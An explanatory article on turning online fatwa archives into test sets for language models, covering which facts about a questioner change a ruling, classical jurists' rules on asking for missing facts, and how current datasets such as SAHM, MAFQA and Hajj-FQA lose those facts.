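# Testing language models on published fatwas after the questioner's details are removed

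## Fatwas, fatwa archives and the tests built from them

A fatwa is a non-binding answer by a qualified scholar to a question about Islamic law. Scholars have put a great many fatwas online, and computer scientists have been turning them into tests since at least 2015. The early tests were for programs that picked the right answer from a list, while the current ones are mostly for large language models, which can write their own answers. A fatwa answers one person based on the facts that person gave, so it does not always suit a test, which usually asks a short general question and accepts one answer.

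*MAFQA* (Al-Qahtani, Alkhamees and Ykhlef, 2026) reprints a fatwa that shows the problem, taken from the website of the late Saudi scholar Muhammad ibn Uthaymin. The questioner asked for the ruling on elderly people who start reciting al-Fatiha, the opening chapter of the Qur'an, while seated at prayer and finish it standing. Ibn Uthaymin gave two rulings, depending on why they sit. If they are too weak to get up in time, there is no harm in it. If they sit out of laziness, it is forbidden and their prayer is void.

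A test builder might shorten this to "May a worshipper recite part of al-Fatiha sitting down?" and record "yes" as the correct answer. A model that replies "not if he is able to stand" would be repeating half of the fatwa but might still score zero. Al-Qahtani and colleagues instead kept both halves. The worshipper's ability to stand is the deciding fact, meaning a fact about the questioner or the case that would change the ruling if it were different.

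### Muftis, judges and manuals

The scholar who gives a fatwa is a mufti, and the person who asks for it is the questioner (in Arabic, *mustafti*). The questioner usually wants a ruling, or *hukm*, which is the legal classification of an act as, say, obligatory, permitted or forbidden, or of a prayer or a contract as valid or invalid. Many therefore ask a "what" question, typically "What is the ruling on…?" Such questions made up 70% of the 388 fatwa questions that Al-Qahtani and colleagues selected for needing several steps of reasoning, and 88% of those in *Hajj-FQA*, a dataset on the pilgrimage to Mecca that Aleid and Azmi published in 2025. Questions phrased this way sound general even when the questioner has a very particular problem.

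A judge in an Islamic court also applies the law to cases, but he hears both parties, weighs evidence and issues a judgment that binds them. A mufti normally accepts the questioner's account without hearing the other party or weighing evidence, and the questioner can follow the answer, ignore it or ask somebody else. The text of the question is therefore often the only record of the facts on which a fatwa is based.

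Law manuals state rules for whole classes of people and acts, such as the rule that whoever is able to stand must stand for the obligatory prayer. A mufti has to decide whether a particular old man is able to stand, which the writer of a manual never has to do. If the mufti can't tell, he can ask a clarifying question, which requests the missing fact before he gives any ruling. Or he can give a conditional answer, with different rulings for different facts, as ibn Uthaymin did.

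Most manuals also belong to a school of law (*madhhab*), one of the established traditions of Islamic legal doctrine. Sunni Muslims have four, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and Shia Muslims have their own. The schools agree on much but differ on many details, so two muftis can give opposite rulings on the same facts and each be correct under his own school's doctrine.

### What the archives hold

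A fatwa archive is a published collection of questions and fatwas, today usually a searchable website. For *A Data-Driven Exploration of a New Islamic Fatwas Dataset*, Alyemny, Al-Khalifa and Mirza (2023) collected 130,182 records from 13 Arabic archives into a dataset named Fatwaset. Their inventory is a good guide to what is available.

Who answers depends on the site. Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia have official fatwa bodies that publish the answers of their own muftis. Alyemny and colleagues list each of these bodies as a Dar al-Ifta ("house of fatwas"). Other sites collect the fatwas of one man, such as ibn Uthaymin or Abd al-Aziz ibn Baz, a former grand mufti of Saudi Arabia. IslamWeb, based in Qatar, takes questions from the public. *Exploring gender differences in fatwa through machine learning* likens it to a community question-and-answer site, except that qualified legal scholars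 answer the questions. IslamQA, founded by the Syrian-born scholar Muhammad al-Munajjid, also publishes answers to readers' questions.

The largest share of Fatwaset, 47,098 records, comes from a Saudi site named FatwaPedia. Ibn Baz's site supplied 27,111, the Saudi fatwa body 20,000, IslamWeb 11,662 and ibn Uthaymin's site 9,125. The Egyptian body supplied 3,769, the Jordanian body 3,146 and IslamQA only 195. An archive can hold far more fatwas than the collectors took. The IslamQA records are plainly a small sample, and *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (2025) reports that the organisers of a 2025 competition on inheritance law drew on a corpus of 32,000 IslamWeb fatwas.

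The sites that Alyemny and colleagues list under Saudi Arabia together account for 81% of the records. Official scholarship in that country leans heavily on the Hanbali school, so a test sampled at random from these records will have the same lean, whether or not its questions mention a school.

A record consists of the question, the answer (on some sites only as an audio clip) and a few labels. The Egyptian and Jordanian bodies give titles, a fatwa number, a publication date and the mufti's name. IslamWeb gives titles, a number and a date but doesn't name the mufti. None of the 13 sites has a field for details about the questioner, such as country, age, sex or school of law. Any such details that an archive preserves are in the text of the question, in the questioner's own words.

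The amount of personal detail in the questions varies a lot. *SemEval-2015 Task 3* (Nakov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2019) describes the IslamWeb questions as ranging from the general ("How to pray?") to the very personal, where someone asks how to deal with a problem in their life. The answers follow a more regular pattern. The scholar introduces the topic, sets out the general rules, and then answers the specific question, usually with links to related fatwas. If a test builder keeps the general rules and drops the specific answer, the result is close to a page from a manual.

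### Items, reference answers and judges

A benchmark, or test for a language model, is a set of items. Each item pairs a question with a reference answer, which a person or program uses to score the model's reply. Some items also include answer options or labels.

*SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Arabic finance and Islamic commercial law, uses one set of fatwas for both common test formats. In the multiple-choice version, the model receives a question with four options and returns a letter. One option comes from the fatwa, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the three wrong answers to reflect common misconceptions. Scoring only requires checking whether the letter matches the correct option.

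In the free-text version, the model writes its own answer, and the reference answers average about 90 words. These replies can't be scored by matching letters, so Elbadry and colleagues used a model judge, a second language model that scores each reply against the reference answer. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave each reply a score from 0 to 10. They instructed it to consider agreement with the reference ruling, whether the reply kept the important conditions, and correctness, clarity and grounding.

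The models' results depend on the question format. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two openly available models, scored about the same on the multiple-choice fatwa items, with 84.90% and 84.65% correct. On free-text answers, the judge gave Llama an average of 4.8 points and Qwen 5.4, and both seem well short of mastery. Picking the correct ruling from four options is easier than writing one. A model that guesses at random will also be right about one time in four here, and one time in six on tests with six options.

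Multiple-choice tests also don't let a model abstain, that is, decline to give a ruling, unless the builder writes an option for it. Partly for this reason, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) built a free-text test, IslamicFaithQA, in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*. The test has 3,810 items in Arabic and English, and a model judge marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They used only questions with a single short answer so that this strict marking would be workable. They acknowledge in a footnote that many Islamic questions have several valid answers across the schools, and they leave those for future work.

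*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) introduces FiqhQA, a test of 960 questions covering the four Sunni schools, which counts abstentions as well as correct answers. Neither approach settles how to score a clarifying question such as "Are you able to stand?", which is not a ruling but not quite a refusal to give one.

### Fatwas, law books and scripture

Researchers often group all these tests together as Islamic question answering, although they measure different things. Ibn Uthaymin's fatwa on the elderly worshippers is again a useful example, because in it he quotes a hadith, a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did. The Prophet tells a man to pray seated if he cannot stand, and lying on his side if he cannot sit.

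A test builder could ask what the Prophet told such a man to do. The answer is in the text and is the same for every reader. The builder could also ask whether a prayer is valid if someone who can stand recites sitting down. That is a rule from a law book, and the question includes the condition needed to answer it. Or the builder could copy the original question about the elderly people, but the answer would depend on a fact that the question doesn't include.

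Tests on scripture include Qur'an QA 2022, a competition with 1,337 questions on passages of the Qur'an, and HAQA, with 1,598 question-answer records on hadith. *A Benchmark Dataset with Larger Context for Non-Factoid Question Answering* (2024) has over 73,000 question-answer pairs on the Qur'an, its commentaries and hadith. A model can do well on all of these and still be bad at giving fatwas, because none of them requires it to apply a text to a person's circumstances.

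Among the tests built from law books, *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) has 718 items from 38 works across seven schools. FiqhQA takes its rulings from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. Besides its fatwa items, SAHM has 811 items on the written standards of AAOIFI, the accounting and auditing body for Islamic finance. For *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) took 3,465 items from 35 works in seven fields of Islamic scholarship, including law. All six of their law books are Shafi'i, and they do not claim to cover the other schools. Books have an advantage as a source because a test builder who records the book also records the school, which few fatwa records allow.

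The first test built from fatwas was the Arabic half of SemEval-2015 Task 3, a shared task (a competition in which the organisers supply the data and teams submit systems). Nakov and colleagues gave each of 1,700 IslamWeb questions five candidate answers, and systems had to label each answer as direct, related or irrelevant. They chose the shortest questions and answers on the site because long ones are harder to process, which was sensible for the software of 2015 but probably also favoured questions with few personal details.

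Later tests were designed to require more reasoning. MAFQA breaks its 388 questions into 938 subquestions, one for each step towards the ruling. QIAS 2025, the inheritance law competition mentioned above, requires entrants to identify the heirs and their shares. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes its items as multiple-choice questions made from IslamWeb fatwas, with six options and one correct answer. For *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a question-answering system, researchers extracted 887 inheritance cases from the same site to check a calculator. Inheritance questions partly avoid the problem of missing facts, because nobody can work out a share without a list of the surviving relatives, so the list stays in the question.

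Several datasets mix their sources. The second part of QIAS 2025, on general Islamic knowledge, came from 25 reference works. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) combines the Qur'an, hadith and law in 10,013 multiple-choice questions. Bhatia and colleagues took questions from Hajj-FQA, QIAS and PalmX (a quiz on Arabic and Islamic culture) and had another model rewrite them. Averages over sets like these are hard to interpret, because a model that earns most of its points on scripture and arithmetic could get the same total as one that is good at applying rulings to people.

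The main datasets, grouped by what their builders worked from:

| Dataset | Year | Source type | Size | Format | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2015 Task 3 (Arabic) | 2015 | Fatwas | 1,700 questions, five candidate answers each | Label each answer | Nakov and colleagues |
| Fatwaset | 2023 | Fatwas | 130,182 records | Raw collection, not a test | Alyemny and colleagues |
| Hajj-FQA | 2025 | Fatwas | 2,826 pairs from 800 fatwas | Find the answer in a fatwa | *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* |
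| QIAS 2025, inheritance | 2025 | Fatwas | 11,446 items, including training data | Multiple choice, six options | *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* |
| Fanar-Sadiq inheritance cases | 2026 | Fatwas | 887 cases | Heirs in, shares out | *Fanar-Sadiq* |
| MAFQA | 2026 | Fatwas | 388 questions, 938 subquestions | Free text | Al-Qahtani and colleagues |
| SAHM, fatwa items | 2026 | Fatwas | 2,000 free text, 2,000 multiple choice | Both | Elbadry and colleagues |
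| QIAS 2025, general knowledge | 2025 | Reference works | 22,000 items together with the inheritance part | Multiple choice, four options | Bhatia and colleagues; Gaben and colleagues |
| FiqhQA | 2025 | Law encyclopedia | 960 questions | Free text, abstention counted | *Sacred or Synthetic?* |
| IslamicLegalBench | 2026 | Law books | 718 items | Judged answers, 13 task types | *IslamicLegalBench*; Gaben and colleagues |
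| SAHM, standards items | 2026 | Finance standards | 811 items | Free text | Elbadry and colleagues |
| IslamicTurathBench | 2026 | Books in seven fields, including law | 3,465 items | Multiple choice and free text | Gaben and colleagues |
| Qur'an QA 2022 | 2022 | Qur'an | 1,337 items | Reading comprehension | Bhatia and colleagues |
| HAQA | 2023 | Hadith | 1,598 records | Question-answer pairs | Al-Qahtani and colleagues |
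| Non-factoid question set | 2024 | Qur'an, commentary, hadith | Over 73,000 pairs | Paragraph-length answers | *A Benchmark Dataset with Larger Context for Non-Factoid Question Answering* |
| IslamicMMLU | 2026 | Mixed: Qur'an, hadith, law | 10,013 items | Multiple choice | *IslamicMMLU* |
| IslamicFaithQA | 2026 | Mixed: rewritten from earlier datasets | 3,810 items | Free text, abstention counted | Bhatia and colleagues |

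## Which facts about the questioner change a ruling

Two people can ask a mufti the same question and need different answers. Two short reports from the first generations of Islam show this. In one, the Prophet Muhammad answers a question about fasting, and in the other, his cousin Ibn Abbas, a leading early scholar, answers one about murder.

### One question, two answers

Abu Hurayra, a companion of the Prophet, reports that two men separately asked the Prophet whether someone who is fasting may embrace his wife. The Prophet allowed it for the first man, who was old, and forbade it for the second, who was young. The report is *Sunan Abi Dawud 2387*, in one of the main Sunni hadith collections.

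The Prophet gives no reason in this version. In a note to an online edition, *Hadith 2387*, Umar Farooq Saeedi explains the difference by self-control. An old man can usually control his desire, while a young man might do something that breaks his fast. If Saeedi is right, the deciding fact is self-control, and age is only a sign of it. In *Sunan Abi Dawud 2382*, the Prophet's wife Aisha recalls that he kissed and embraced while fasting, but had more control over his desire than anyone else.

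Jurists call the reason behind a ruling its *illa*. In *A Sober Second Thought*, the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research institute, illustrates the idea with a household rule against leaving the house after 7 pm, because it is dark by then and the dark is dangerous. If the rule was made in winter, its reason doesn't apply at 7 pm in summer, when it is still light. Age, like the hour in this example, stands in for the reason, so a young man with firm self-control might well get the old man's answer.

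Hadith scholars grade reports for reliability, from *sahih* (sound) through *hasan* (fair) to weak. In *Hadith 2387*, the 20th-century scholar al-Albani grades the fasting report *hasan sahih*, and Zubair Ali Zai grades its chain of narrators *hasan*. But in *Hadith 2006*, the same report in a later anthology, al-Albani grades it weak, so he seems to have judged it differently in different books. He graded Aisha's report sound.

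Abu Amina Elias' *Ibn Abbas on Fatwa* (2015) recounts that a man asked Ibn Abbas whether someone who kills a believer can repent. Ibn Abbas said no, there is only hellfire. After the man left, people sitting nearby objected that Ibn Abbas had earlier given the opposite answer. He replied that he suspected the man was angry and intended to kill a believer. They followed the man and found that this was true.

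The answer depends on whether the killing has already happened. Someone who has killed needs to hear that he can repent, while someone planning to kill shouldn't hear in advance that God will forgive him. Abu Amina Elias takes the report from the early collection of Ibn Abi Shaybah and cites the medieval scholar Ibn Hajar for its grade of *hasan*. He also quotes the 8th-century jurist Sufyan al-Thawri, who said that scholars generally answered no, but told a man who had already killed to repent.

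The man never told Ibn Abbas what he was planning, so neither the question nor the answer contains the deciding fact. We know it only because the bystanders asked Ibn Abbas about his answer.

Other reports complicate the story. In *Sahih Muslim 3023 e* Ibn Abbas again says that an intentional killer cannot repent, and he argues that a later verse of the Qur'an abrogated the one offering repentance. In *Sunan Ibn Majah 2621* he gives a strict answer even about a killer who has already repented and done good deeds. IslamWeb's *Whether repentance of killer is accepted* (2016) mentions two famous views reported from him. He may have changed his mind. The story is better evidence that early Muslims expected a scholar to fit his answer to the person than of what Ibn Abbas believed about murderers.

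### Kinds of deciding fact

The facts that change rulings fall into a few kinds. The table gives an example of each, phrased as a short general question like those in tests.

| Kind of fact | Question | How the answer varies |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | A husband tells his wife "go back to your family". Are they divorced? | Many jurists: yes if he meant it as a divorce, no if he didn't |
| Ability or hardship | Must a Muslim fast today, in Ramadan? | A healthy adult must; a sick person may make up the day later |
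| Necessity | May a Muslim eat an animal that died by itself? | No, unless he is starving and has nothing else |
| Custom | Must a buyer see every room of a house? | Yes where rooms usually differ; no where builders make them all alike |
| Local meaning of words | A man swears off meat and then eats fish. Has he broken his oath? | It depends on whether people where he lives count fish as "meat" |
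| Place and time | May a court accept a witness of imperfect character? | Yes where upright people are rare; otherwise no |
| Prior acts | May a menstruating pilgrim leave Mecca without the farewell circuits of the Kaaba? | Yes, if she has already completed the main circuits |
| School followed | Can an adult woman marry without a guardian? | Hanafi school: in general, yes; the other three Sunni schools: no |

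The house and witness examples come from Islamway's *Is it correct to think that fatwas may vary*. The house example goes back to Ali Haydar's commentary on the Ottoman civil code, which explains that builders used to make all the rooms of a house the same, so a buyer who had seen a few didn't need to see the rest. Once rooms began to vary in size and shape, the buyer had to see them all. Both answers presumably follow from the same rule, that a buyer should know what he is buying.

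Ibn Abbas gave the pilgrimage ruling to people from Medina. They refused at first to follow him because another companion, Zayd, had told them the opposite. They were behaving a little like followers of a school of law, long before the schools existed.

These kinds of fact overlap, and "place and time" often stands for something else that varies with them. *Irsyad Usul al-Feqh Siri ke-31*, from the Federal Territory Mufti's Office in Malaysia, cites al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, who gave one set of opinions in Iraq and a newer set in Egypt. The office attributes the difference to the two places. Some of it may equally have come from al-Shafi'i finding new evidence or reconsidering his views, which would make it a poor guide to how a change of country affects a ruling.

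A questioner will usually mention some of these facts without prompting. A woman asking about the farewell circuits, for example, is likely to explain how far she has got with her pilgrimage. Questioners are much more likely to leave out local custom, because everyone around them shares it and they don't think of it as different elsewhere. Many people don't state their school of law either, although some tests include it in the question.

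### Rulings that vary and rulings that stay fixed

In a passage translated in Akram Nadwi's *Importance of Context in Religious Fatwas*, al-Qarafi, a 13th-century Maliki jurist in Egypt, tells the mufti not to apply the customs of his own land to a visitor from elsewhere. The mufti should ask about the visitor's customs and answer according to those, regardless of what is written in his books. Al-Qarafi considered it a religious error to keep following the written texts after the custom behind them had disappeared.

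Ibn al-Qayyim, a 14th-century Hanbali jurist from Damascus, wrote a long discussion of why fatwas change. Hallaq (2001), in *Authority, Continuity, and Change in Islamic Law*, cites it as a major treatment of the maxim that the fatwa changes with changing times. In another work, *Ighathat al-Lahfan*, Ibn al-Qayyim held that religious duties, prohibitions and the penalties fixed by scripture stay the same in every time and place. He held that rulings vary only where they depend on the public interest of the moment, such as the kind and severity of punishments that scripture leaves to the judge.

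A fixed ruling may not apply to a particular person. Ibn al-Qayyim gives the example of the caliph Umar ibn al-Khattab, who did not impose the fixed penalty for theft during a famine. The penalty stayed in the law, but it was not meant for a thief who was starving. The Malaysian office makes a similar point about children, who have no religious duties until puberty. Their duties begin then because their situation has changed, while God's command has stayed the same.

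According to *The position of custom ('Urf/'Adat) in issuing fatwa*, Ibn Abidin, a Hanafi jurist who died in Damascus in 1836, held that changes in custom affect only the rulings that rest on custom, not those that rest directly on the Qur'an or the Prophet's example. In his view, custom could narrow the application of a scriptural text but could not contradict it outright. He considered even the Hanafi school's most authoritative early doctrines open to revision if they rested on custom.

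Abu Yusuf, the senior disciple of Abu Hanifa and a founder of Ibn Abidin's school, may have gone further than Ibn Abidin. Brown, in *How Much Does Islamic Law Change When Customs Change?*, discusses a remark by Abu Yusuf that, on its face, means a ruling from the Qur'an or hadith should also change if the text itself reflected an Arabian custom that has since disappeared. Brown points out how much this could change, including the rule that a son inherits twice as much as his sister. Ibn Abidin's narrower position would leave the inheritance rule unchanged.

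Questions about worship need background about the questioner, as questions about trade or marriage do. Fixed rulings do not change with custom, but they still depend on ability, necessity and what the person has already done. The duty to pray is as fixed as any in Islam, yet ibn Uthaymin's fatwa on the elderly worshippers depended on whether they were able to stand.

### The duty to ask

Medieval jurists' manuals for muftis cover the problem of missing facts in some detail. Hallaq describes the basic procedure, drawing on the manual of al-Nawawi, a 13th-century Shafi'i jurist from Syria. If a question is vague or too general, the mufti must question the person who brought it, rewrite the question with the facts included, and only then answer.

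Al-Nawawi acknowledged drawing on an earlier manual by Ibn al-Salah, and the two give much the same advice. Both considered it a mistake for a mufti to give a single unqualified answer when the ruling depends on details. They preferred that the mufti ask the questioner, if he was present, and include his reply in a rewritten question. If the mufti already knew which case applied, he could rule on that case alone, as long as he wrote down the condition. He could also give a conditional answer covering every case, and should do so when there was nobody to ask.

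Al-Qabisi, a Maliki jurist from North Africa, disliked conditional answers because they taught people to cheat. A man who reads "if you said it in anger, you are still married, and if not, you are divorced" knows what to claim next time. Asking about the circumstances before giving a ruling reveals less about which claim would help him. Al-Qabisi's objection is reasonable, and it applies to any source of advice that can't check what people say about themselves, including a website.

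Al-Qarafi's manual, *al-Ihkam*, applies the duty to language. A mufti who doesn't know whether a questioner comes from his own town shouldn't give his usual answer until he has asked where the man is from and what the words mean there. This matters most for oaths, divorces and contracts, where the ruling depends on what somebody meant by a word. *The importance of considering custom (URF-ADAT) in issuing fatwa (IFTA’)* (2017) attributes to Ibn Abidin a similar requirement that a mufti know the customs of his people and place.

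Muftis also took practical steps to get complete questions. Hallaq reports that some would accept a question only if a trained jurist from the questioner's own town had written it out. The 11th-century jurist Abu Ishaq al-Shirazi rewrote questions in his own words. Most Ottoman chief muftis refused questions drafted by private individuals, and one of them, Abu al-Su'ud, wrote instructions for the clerks who did the drafting. A mufti who suspected that a questioner was distorting the facts could begin the fatwa with a formula such as "if the matter is as you have described it", as a warning to any judge who later read it to check the facts.

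A mufti doesn't have to ask about what is already obvious. Al-Rashdi's *"Contextual Indication Renders Questioning Unnecessary" Maxim and Its Applications* examines a legal maxim that says this, mainly for courts and for disputes over money and family matters. Ibn Abbas did something similar when he judged a man's plans by his manner. The drawback is that facts the mufti didn't need to ask about go unrecorded.

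The manuals recommended very short answers, which made the wording of the question even more important. Ibn al-Salah thought a mufti should normally answer with just something like "it is permitted" or "it is not permitted", and leave the arguments to people who write books. All the conditions of the ruling are then in the question, so shortening the question afterwards risks losing some of them.

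### When nobody asked

Jurists faced a version of this problem with hadith, many of which consist of a question to the Prophet and his reply. The Prophet often replied without asking about facts that could have mattered, so jurists had to decide whether his answer applied to everyone.

According to a maxim attributed to al-Shafi'i, roughly, if someone reports a case that could have happened in several ways, and the Prophet rules on it without asking which, his ruling has the force of a general statement. Al-Ansari studies the maxim's applications in *تطبيقات قاعدة ترك الاستفصال في حكاية الحال مع قيام الاحتمال*. The classic example is Ghaylan, who had ten wives when he converted to Islam. The Prophet told him to keep four and part from the others. He didn't ask whether Ghaylan had married them one after another or all in the same contract, so al-Shafi'i concluded that it made no difference.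 Abu Hanifa disagreed and thought a man who had married them in sequence had to keep the first four.

Shia jurists also use the maxim. Mohaghegh Garfami and Delbari, in *ضابطه‌مند کردن قاعدۀ ترک استفصال و تبیین برخی کاربستهای آن*, connect its usefulness to the many Shia reports that record a narrator's question and the answer of the Prophet or an imam.

A second maxim, also attributed to al-Shafi'i, seems to contradict the first. Under this maxim, the report of a case can't be used as proof if it is open to several readings. Jurists often illustrate this with the report that the Prophet prayed inside the Kaaba. The report doesn't specify whether the prayer was obligatory or voluntary, so it can't show that an obligatory prayer is valid there.

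Al-Qarafi reconciled the two maxims by asking whether the situation or the evidence is unclear. In Ghaylan's case the ruling is clear, and only the history of his marriages is unknown. A clear ruling on an unclear situation covers every form the situation could have taken. In the Kaaba report the evidence is unclear, because we don't know what the Prophet did. Other jurists, more simply, applied the first maxim to what the Prophet said and the second to what he did. Both solutions give the same results for Ghaylan and the Kaaba.

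Al-Juwayni, an 11th-century Shafi'i jurist, doubted the first maxim for a more basic reason. The Prophet may have already known how Ghaylan had married and so not needed to ask. If so, his silence proves nothing about men who married differently.

This doubt also applies to another of the fasting reports, Amrayn's *Sunan Abu Dawood 2385*. Umar ibn al-Khattab told the Prophet that he had kissed while fasting. The Prophet asked him what he would think of rinsing his mouth with water during a fast. Umar saw no harm in it, and the Prophet implied that kissing was no different. He didn't ask about Umar's age or self-control, so by the first maxim any fasting person may kiss. But the Prophet knew Umar well and had no need to ask. The report about the old man and the young man also points to a limit that is missing from this one, so someone who had only Umar's report would get the rule wrong for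 the young man.

Both maxims assume that the record is complete. Suppose a fasting man asks a mufti whether he may kiss his wife. The mufti asks his age, hears that he is seventy, and says yes. An editor then publishes only "May a fasting man kiss his wife? Yes." A reader who follows the first maxim will think that the mufti answered without asking anything, and will take the answer as a general rule, which the mufti never gave. A reader who knows about the cut should follow the second maxim and decline to use the record, although the original exchange was clear.

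A mufti's silence also gives less reason to generalise than the Prophet's. Jurists assume that the Prophet would not have left out a condition people needed, but a mufti can forget to ask, be in a hurry, or already know the questioner from the mosque.

### How fatwas became rules in law books

Medieval jurists also removed facts from fatwas on a large scale. In *From Fatwās to Furūʿ*, Hallaq (1994) argued that this was how Islamic law kept up with social change, contrary to an older view that the law became rigid after its first few centuries (*furūʿ* are the detailed rules of the law and the books that contain them). His 2001 book reworks the argument and includes examples of the editing.

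Hallaq uses the term "primary fatwa" for a mufti's answer to a real person, complete with the circumstances. Students or colleagues collected these fatwas, and later jurists edited them for new collections or general law books. Ibn Nujaym, a 16th-century Hanafi, drew on at least twenty fatwa collections for a single commentary.

Editors used two techniques, *tajrid* (stripping away) and *talkhis* (summary). In *tajrid*, they removed names, religious phrases, introductory words such as "he was asked", the mufti's reasoning, and copies of contracts or other documents. Removing a contract completely could distort the case, so they used *talkhis* to keep the substance in fewer words.

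Hallaq's main example is a fatwa by Ibn Rushd, a Maliki jurist in Cordoba who died in 1126 and was the grandfather of the philosopher Averroes. Abu al-Walid stabbed Abd al-Malik in a fight. Abd al-Malik went after him with a relative, Umar, and on the way they met Abu al-Walid's brother, Muhammad. Umar held Muhammad and told Abd al-Malik to strike to kill. Muhammad died. Abu al-Walid wanted Abd al-Malik and Umar executed, and proposed to support his claim with oaths from two cousins in another town. The question was whether the court could execute Abd al-Malik while he was still recovering from his stab wound.

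Ibn Rushd said the court had to wait. If Abd al-Malik died of the wound, his family would have a claim against Abu al-Walid, and an early execution would make that claim impossible to prove. All three men should go to jail in the meantime. If Abd al-Malik recovered, Abu al-Walid and his cousins could swear their oaths and have both attackers executed. If he died, they could still have Umar executed, and Abd al-Malik's family could seek the execution of Abu al-Walid.

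Al-Hattab, a 16th-century Maliki jurist, put this fatwa into a law book and cut it from 248 Arabic words to 110. He left out the names, who owned the knife, a problem with the witnesses' testimony and the fact that the cousins lived elsewhere. He kept the unhealed wound, on which the ruling depends, and the reason for waiting. A judge in another city could apply the shortened version to a different fight.

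Hallaq presents the omissions as details that al-Hattab considered legally irrelevant, and for most of them this is convincing. But the shorter of Hallaq's two translations also leaves out the ruling for when the wounded man dies and keeps the one for when he recovers, which Hallaq doesn't discuss. A trained reader could probably reconstruct the missing ruling from the reason for the delay, which al-Hattab preserved, but someone without legal training might not realise it was missing.

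Removing the reasoning could also remove a fact. In 1122 Ibn Rushd ruled on another killing in Cordoba, in which the victim left young children and adult male relatives. Against the established Maliki view, he held that the adults could not demand the killer's execution, because the decision belonged to the children once they grew up. The recorded question concerns only the relatives' ages. Only his explanation mentions that the killer was drunk, which he thought made his view even more appropriate.

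This kind of editing was defensible because the editors were jurists, who knew the law well enough to judge which facts mattered to it, even if they sometimes judged badly. They also had a theory of why a fatwa could apply to people other than its questioner. Hallaq reports that Ibn al-Qayyim contrasted a judge's decision, which concerns only the parties in court, with a fatwa, which applies to anyone in the same situation. It is therefore essential to record that situation.

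Hallaq's most prominent critic was Norman Calder, a British scholar of Islamic law. In his posthumous *Islamic Jurisprudence in the Classical Era*, Calder agreed that Islamic law could respond to social change in some sense, but he thought Hallaq had misdescribed how. According to Robert Gleave's introduction to the book, Calder saw fatwa collections as works of literature whose compilers chose fatwas that interested jurists and left most of the routine ones on their original slips of paper. He also objected that several famous Hanafi books with "fatwas" in their titles, which Hallaq treats as edited fatwas, are ordinary law books in which the word just means a jurist's opinion. He thought writers of law books mainly kept doctrine stable, and new rules came mostly from scholars extending old ones to new cases in debate.

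Gleave mentions other scholars whose work qualifies this account. Baber Johansen found that Hanafi jurists accepted new doctrine in their commentaries and fatwas but left the school's core texts unchanged. Miriam Hoexter argued that judges often started the changes that muftis later approved. Sherman Jackson studied a fatwa in which al-Qarafi tried to let divorced mothers keep custody of their children, against Maliki doctrine. Jackson found no sign in later manuals that the fatwa had a lasting effect.

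These objections are mostly about how much fatwas changed the law. They weaken Hallaq's description of the editing less, since anyone can compare Ibn Rushd's fatwa with al-Hattab's version of it. But Calder's point about selection matters for anyone who uses the old collections as a sample of what people asked. If he is right, ordinary questions, with their ordinary personal details, were the least likely to survive.

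## How an archived fatwa becomes a test question

When al-Hattab shortened Ibn Rushd's fatwa, he used his judgment as a jurist to decide which facts were legally unnecessary. Test builders now make the same kind of cut to thousands of fatwas at once, and in the newest datasets a language model does most of the cutting. Before that step, an archive publishes its own version of the exchange, a program downloads it, and a filter keeps or discards it.

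Facts can go missing at any of these points. If the archive leaves out something the mufti learned by asking the questioner, no later step can restore it.

### Datasets that leave the question alone

Nakov and colleagues changed the questions very little. Systems in their 2015 competition only had to label existing answers, so nobody needed to shorten a question or write a new reference answer. Each item has the question's title, body, topic category and date. The main loss of detail came earlier, when they picked the shortest questions and answers on IslamWeb.

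Most of the data was labelled automatically. The answer IslamWeb published under a question was labelled direct, answers to linked questions were labelled related, and random answers from elsewhere on the site were labelled irrelevant. The best system reached about 83% accuracy, partly because random answers are easy to spot.

For a harder set of 30 questions, Nakov and colleagues chose wrong answers that shared many words with the question, and labelled the set by hand. They ended up with 45 direct answers, so the annotators seem to have accepted about fifteen that a scholar had written for somebody else. That is fine if the two questioners' circumstances matched, but the paper doesn't mention checking whether they did.

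They also print one complete item, dated June 2008, about putting water on graves. The questioner describes people who sprinkle water on a grave and leave a cup at its head, intending it as charity if a bird or animal drinks from it. Others plant jasmine or another scented plant and water it every Friday when they visit. The questioner asks for the ruling on all these practices.

The scholar replies that all of it is religious innovation (a practice with no basis in the Prophet's example) or leads to false beliefs and invented forms of worship. He adds that anyone who wants to give animals water should do it away from the graves, and refers the reader to two other fatwas.

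One of the answers labelled "related" says that sprinkling a grave with water is forbidden unless the purpose is to firm up the soil. The ruling therefore depends on the purpose, but the direct answer doesn't include this exception. One of the two fatwas that the scholar refers to may well include it, but the printed item has blanks where their numbers should be. The related answer also starts at point 3, without points 1 and 2. This dataset keeps the questions unaltered but has still lost some of the surrounding material.

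Fatwaset goes no further than downloading, so its gaps are mostly those of the websites themselves.

### Splitting fatwas and choosing difficult ones

*Hajj-FQA* splits its 800 fatwas into an average of about three and a half question-answer pairs each, which can separate a ruling from a condition stated two sentences earlier. This does limited damage in the dataset's main task, reading comprehension, because the system has to find the answer in a passage, and a condition missing from the short question may still be there. If somebody later uses the question without the passage, the system can no longer find the condition that way. The best F-score for finding the answer in the passage, which measures overlap with the reference answer, was 72.78%.

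Aleid and Azmi also used the data to test whether programs can recognise duplicate questions and duplicate answers. An Arabic model, AraBERT, reached a precision of over 99% on both tasks. This is useful for archives full of repeated questions, but a program might also match questions that only look alike. Two women could ask about leaving Mecca during menstruation when only one has completed the main circuits of the Kaaba. Their questions might share almost every word and still need different rulings. A high score is reassuring only if the people who labelled the data treated such pairs as different.

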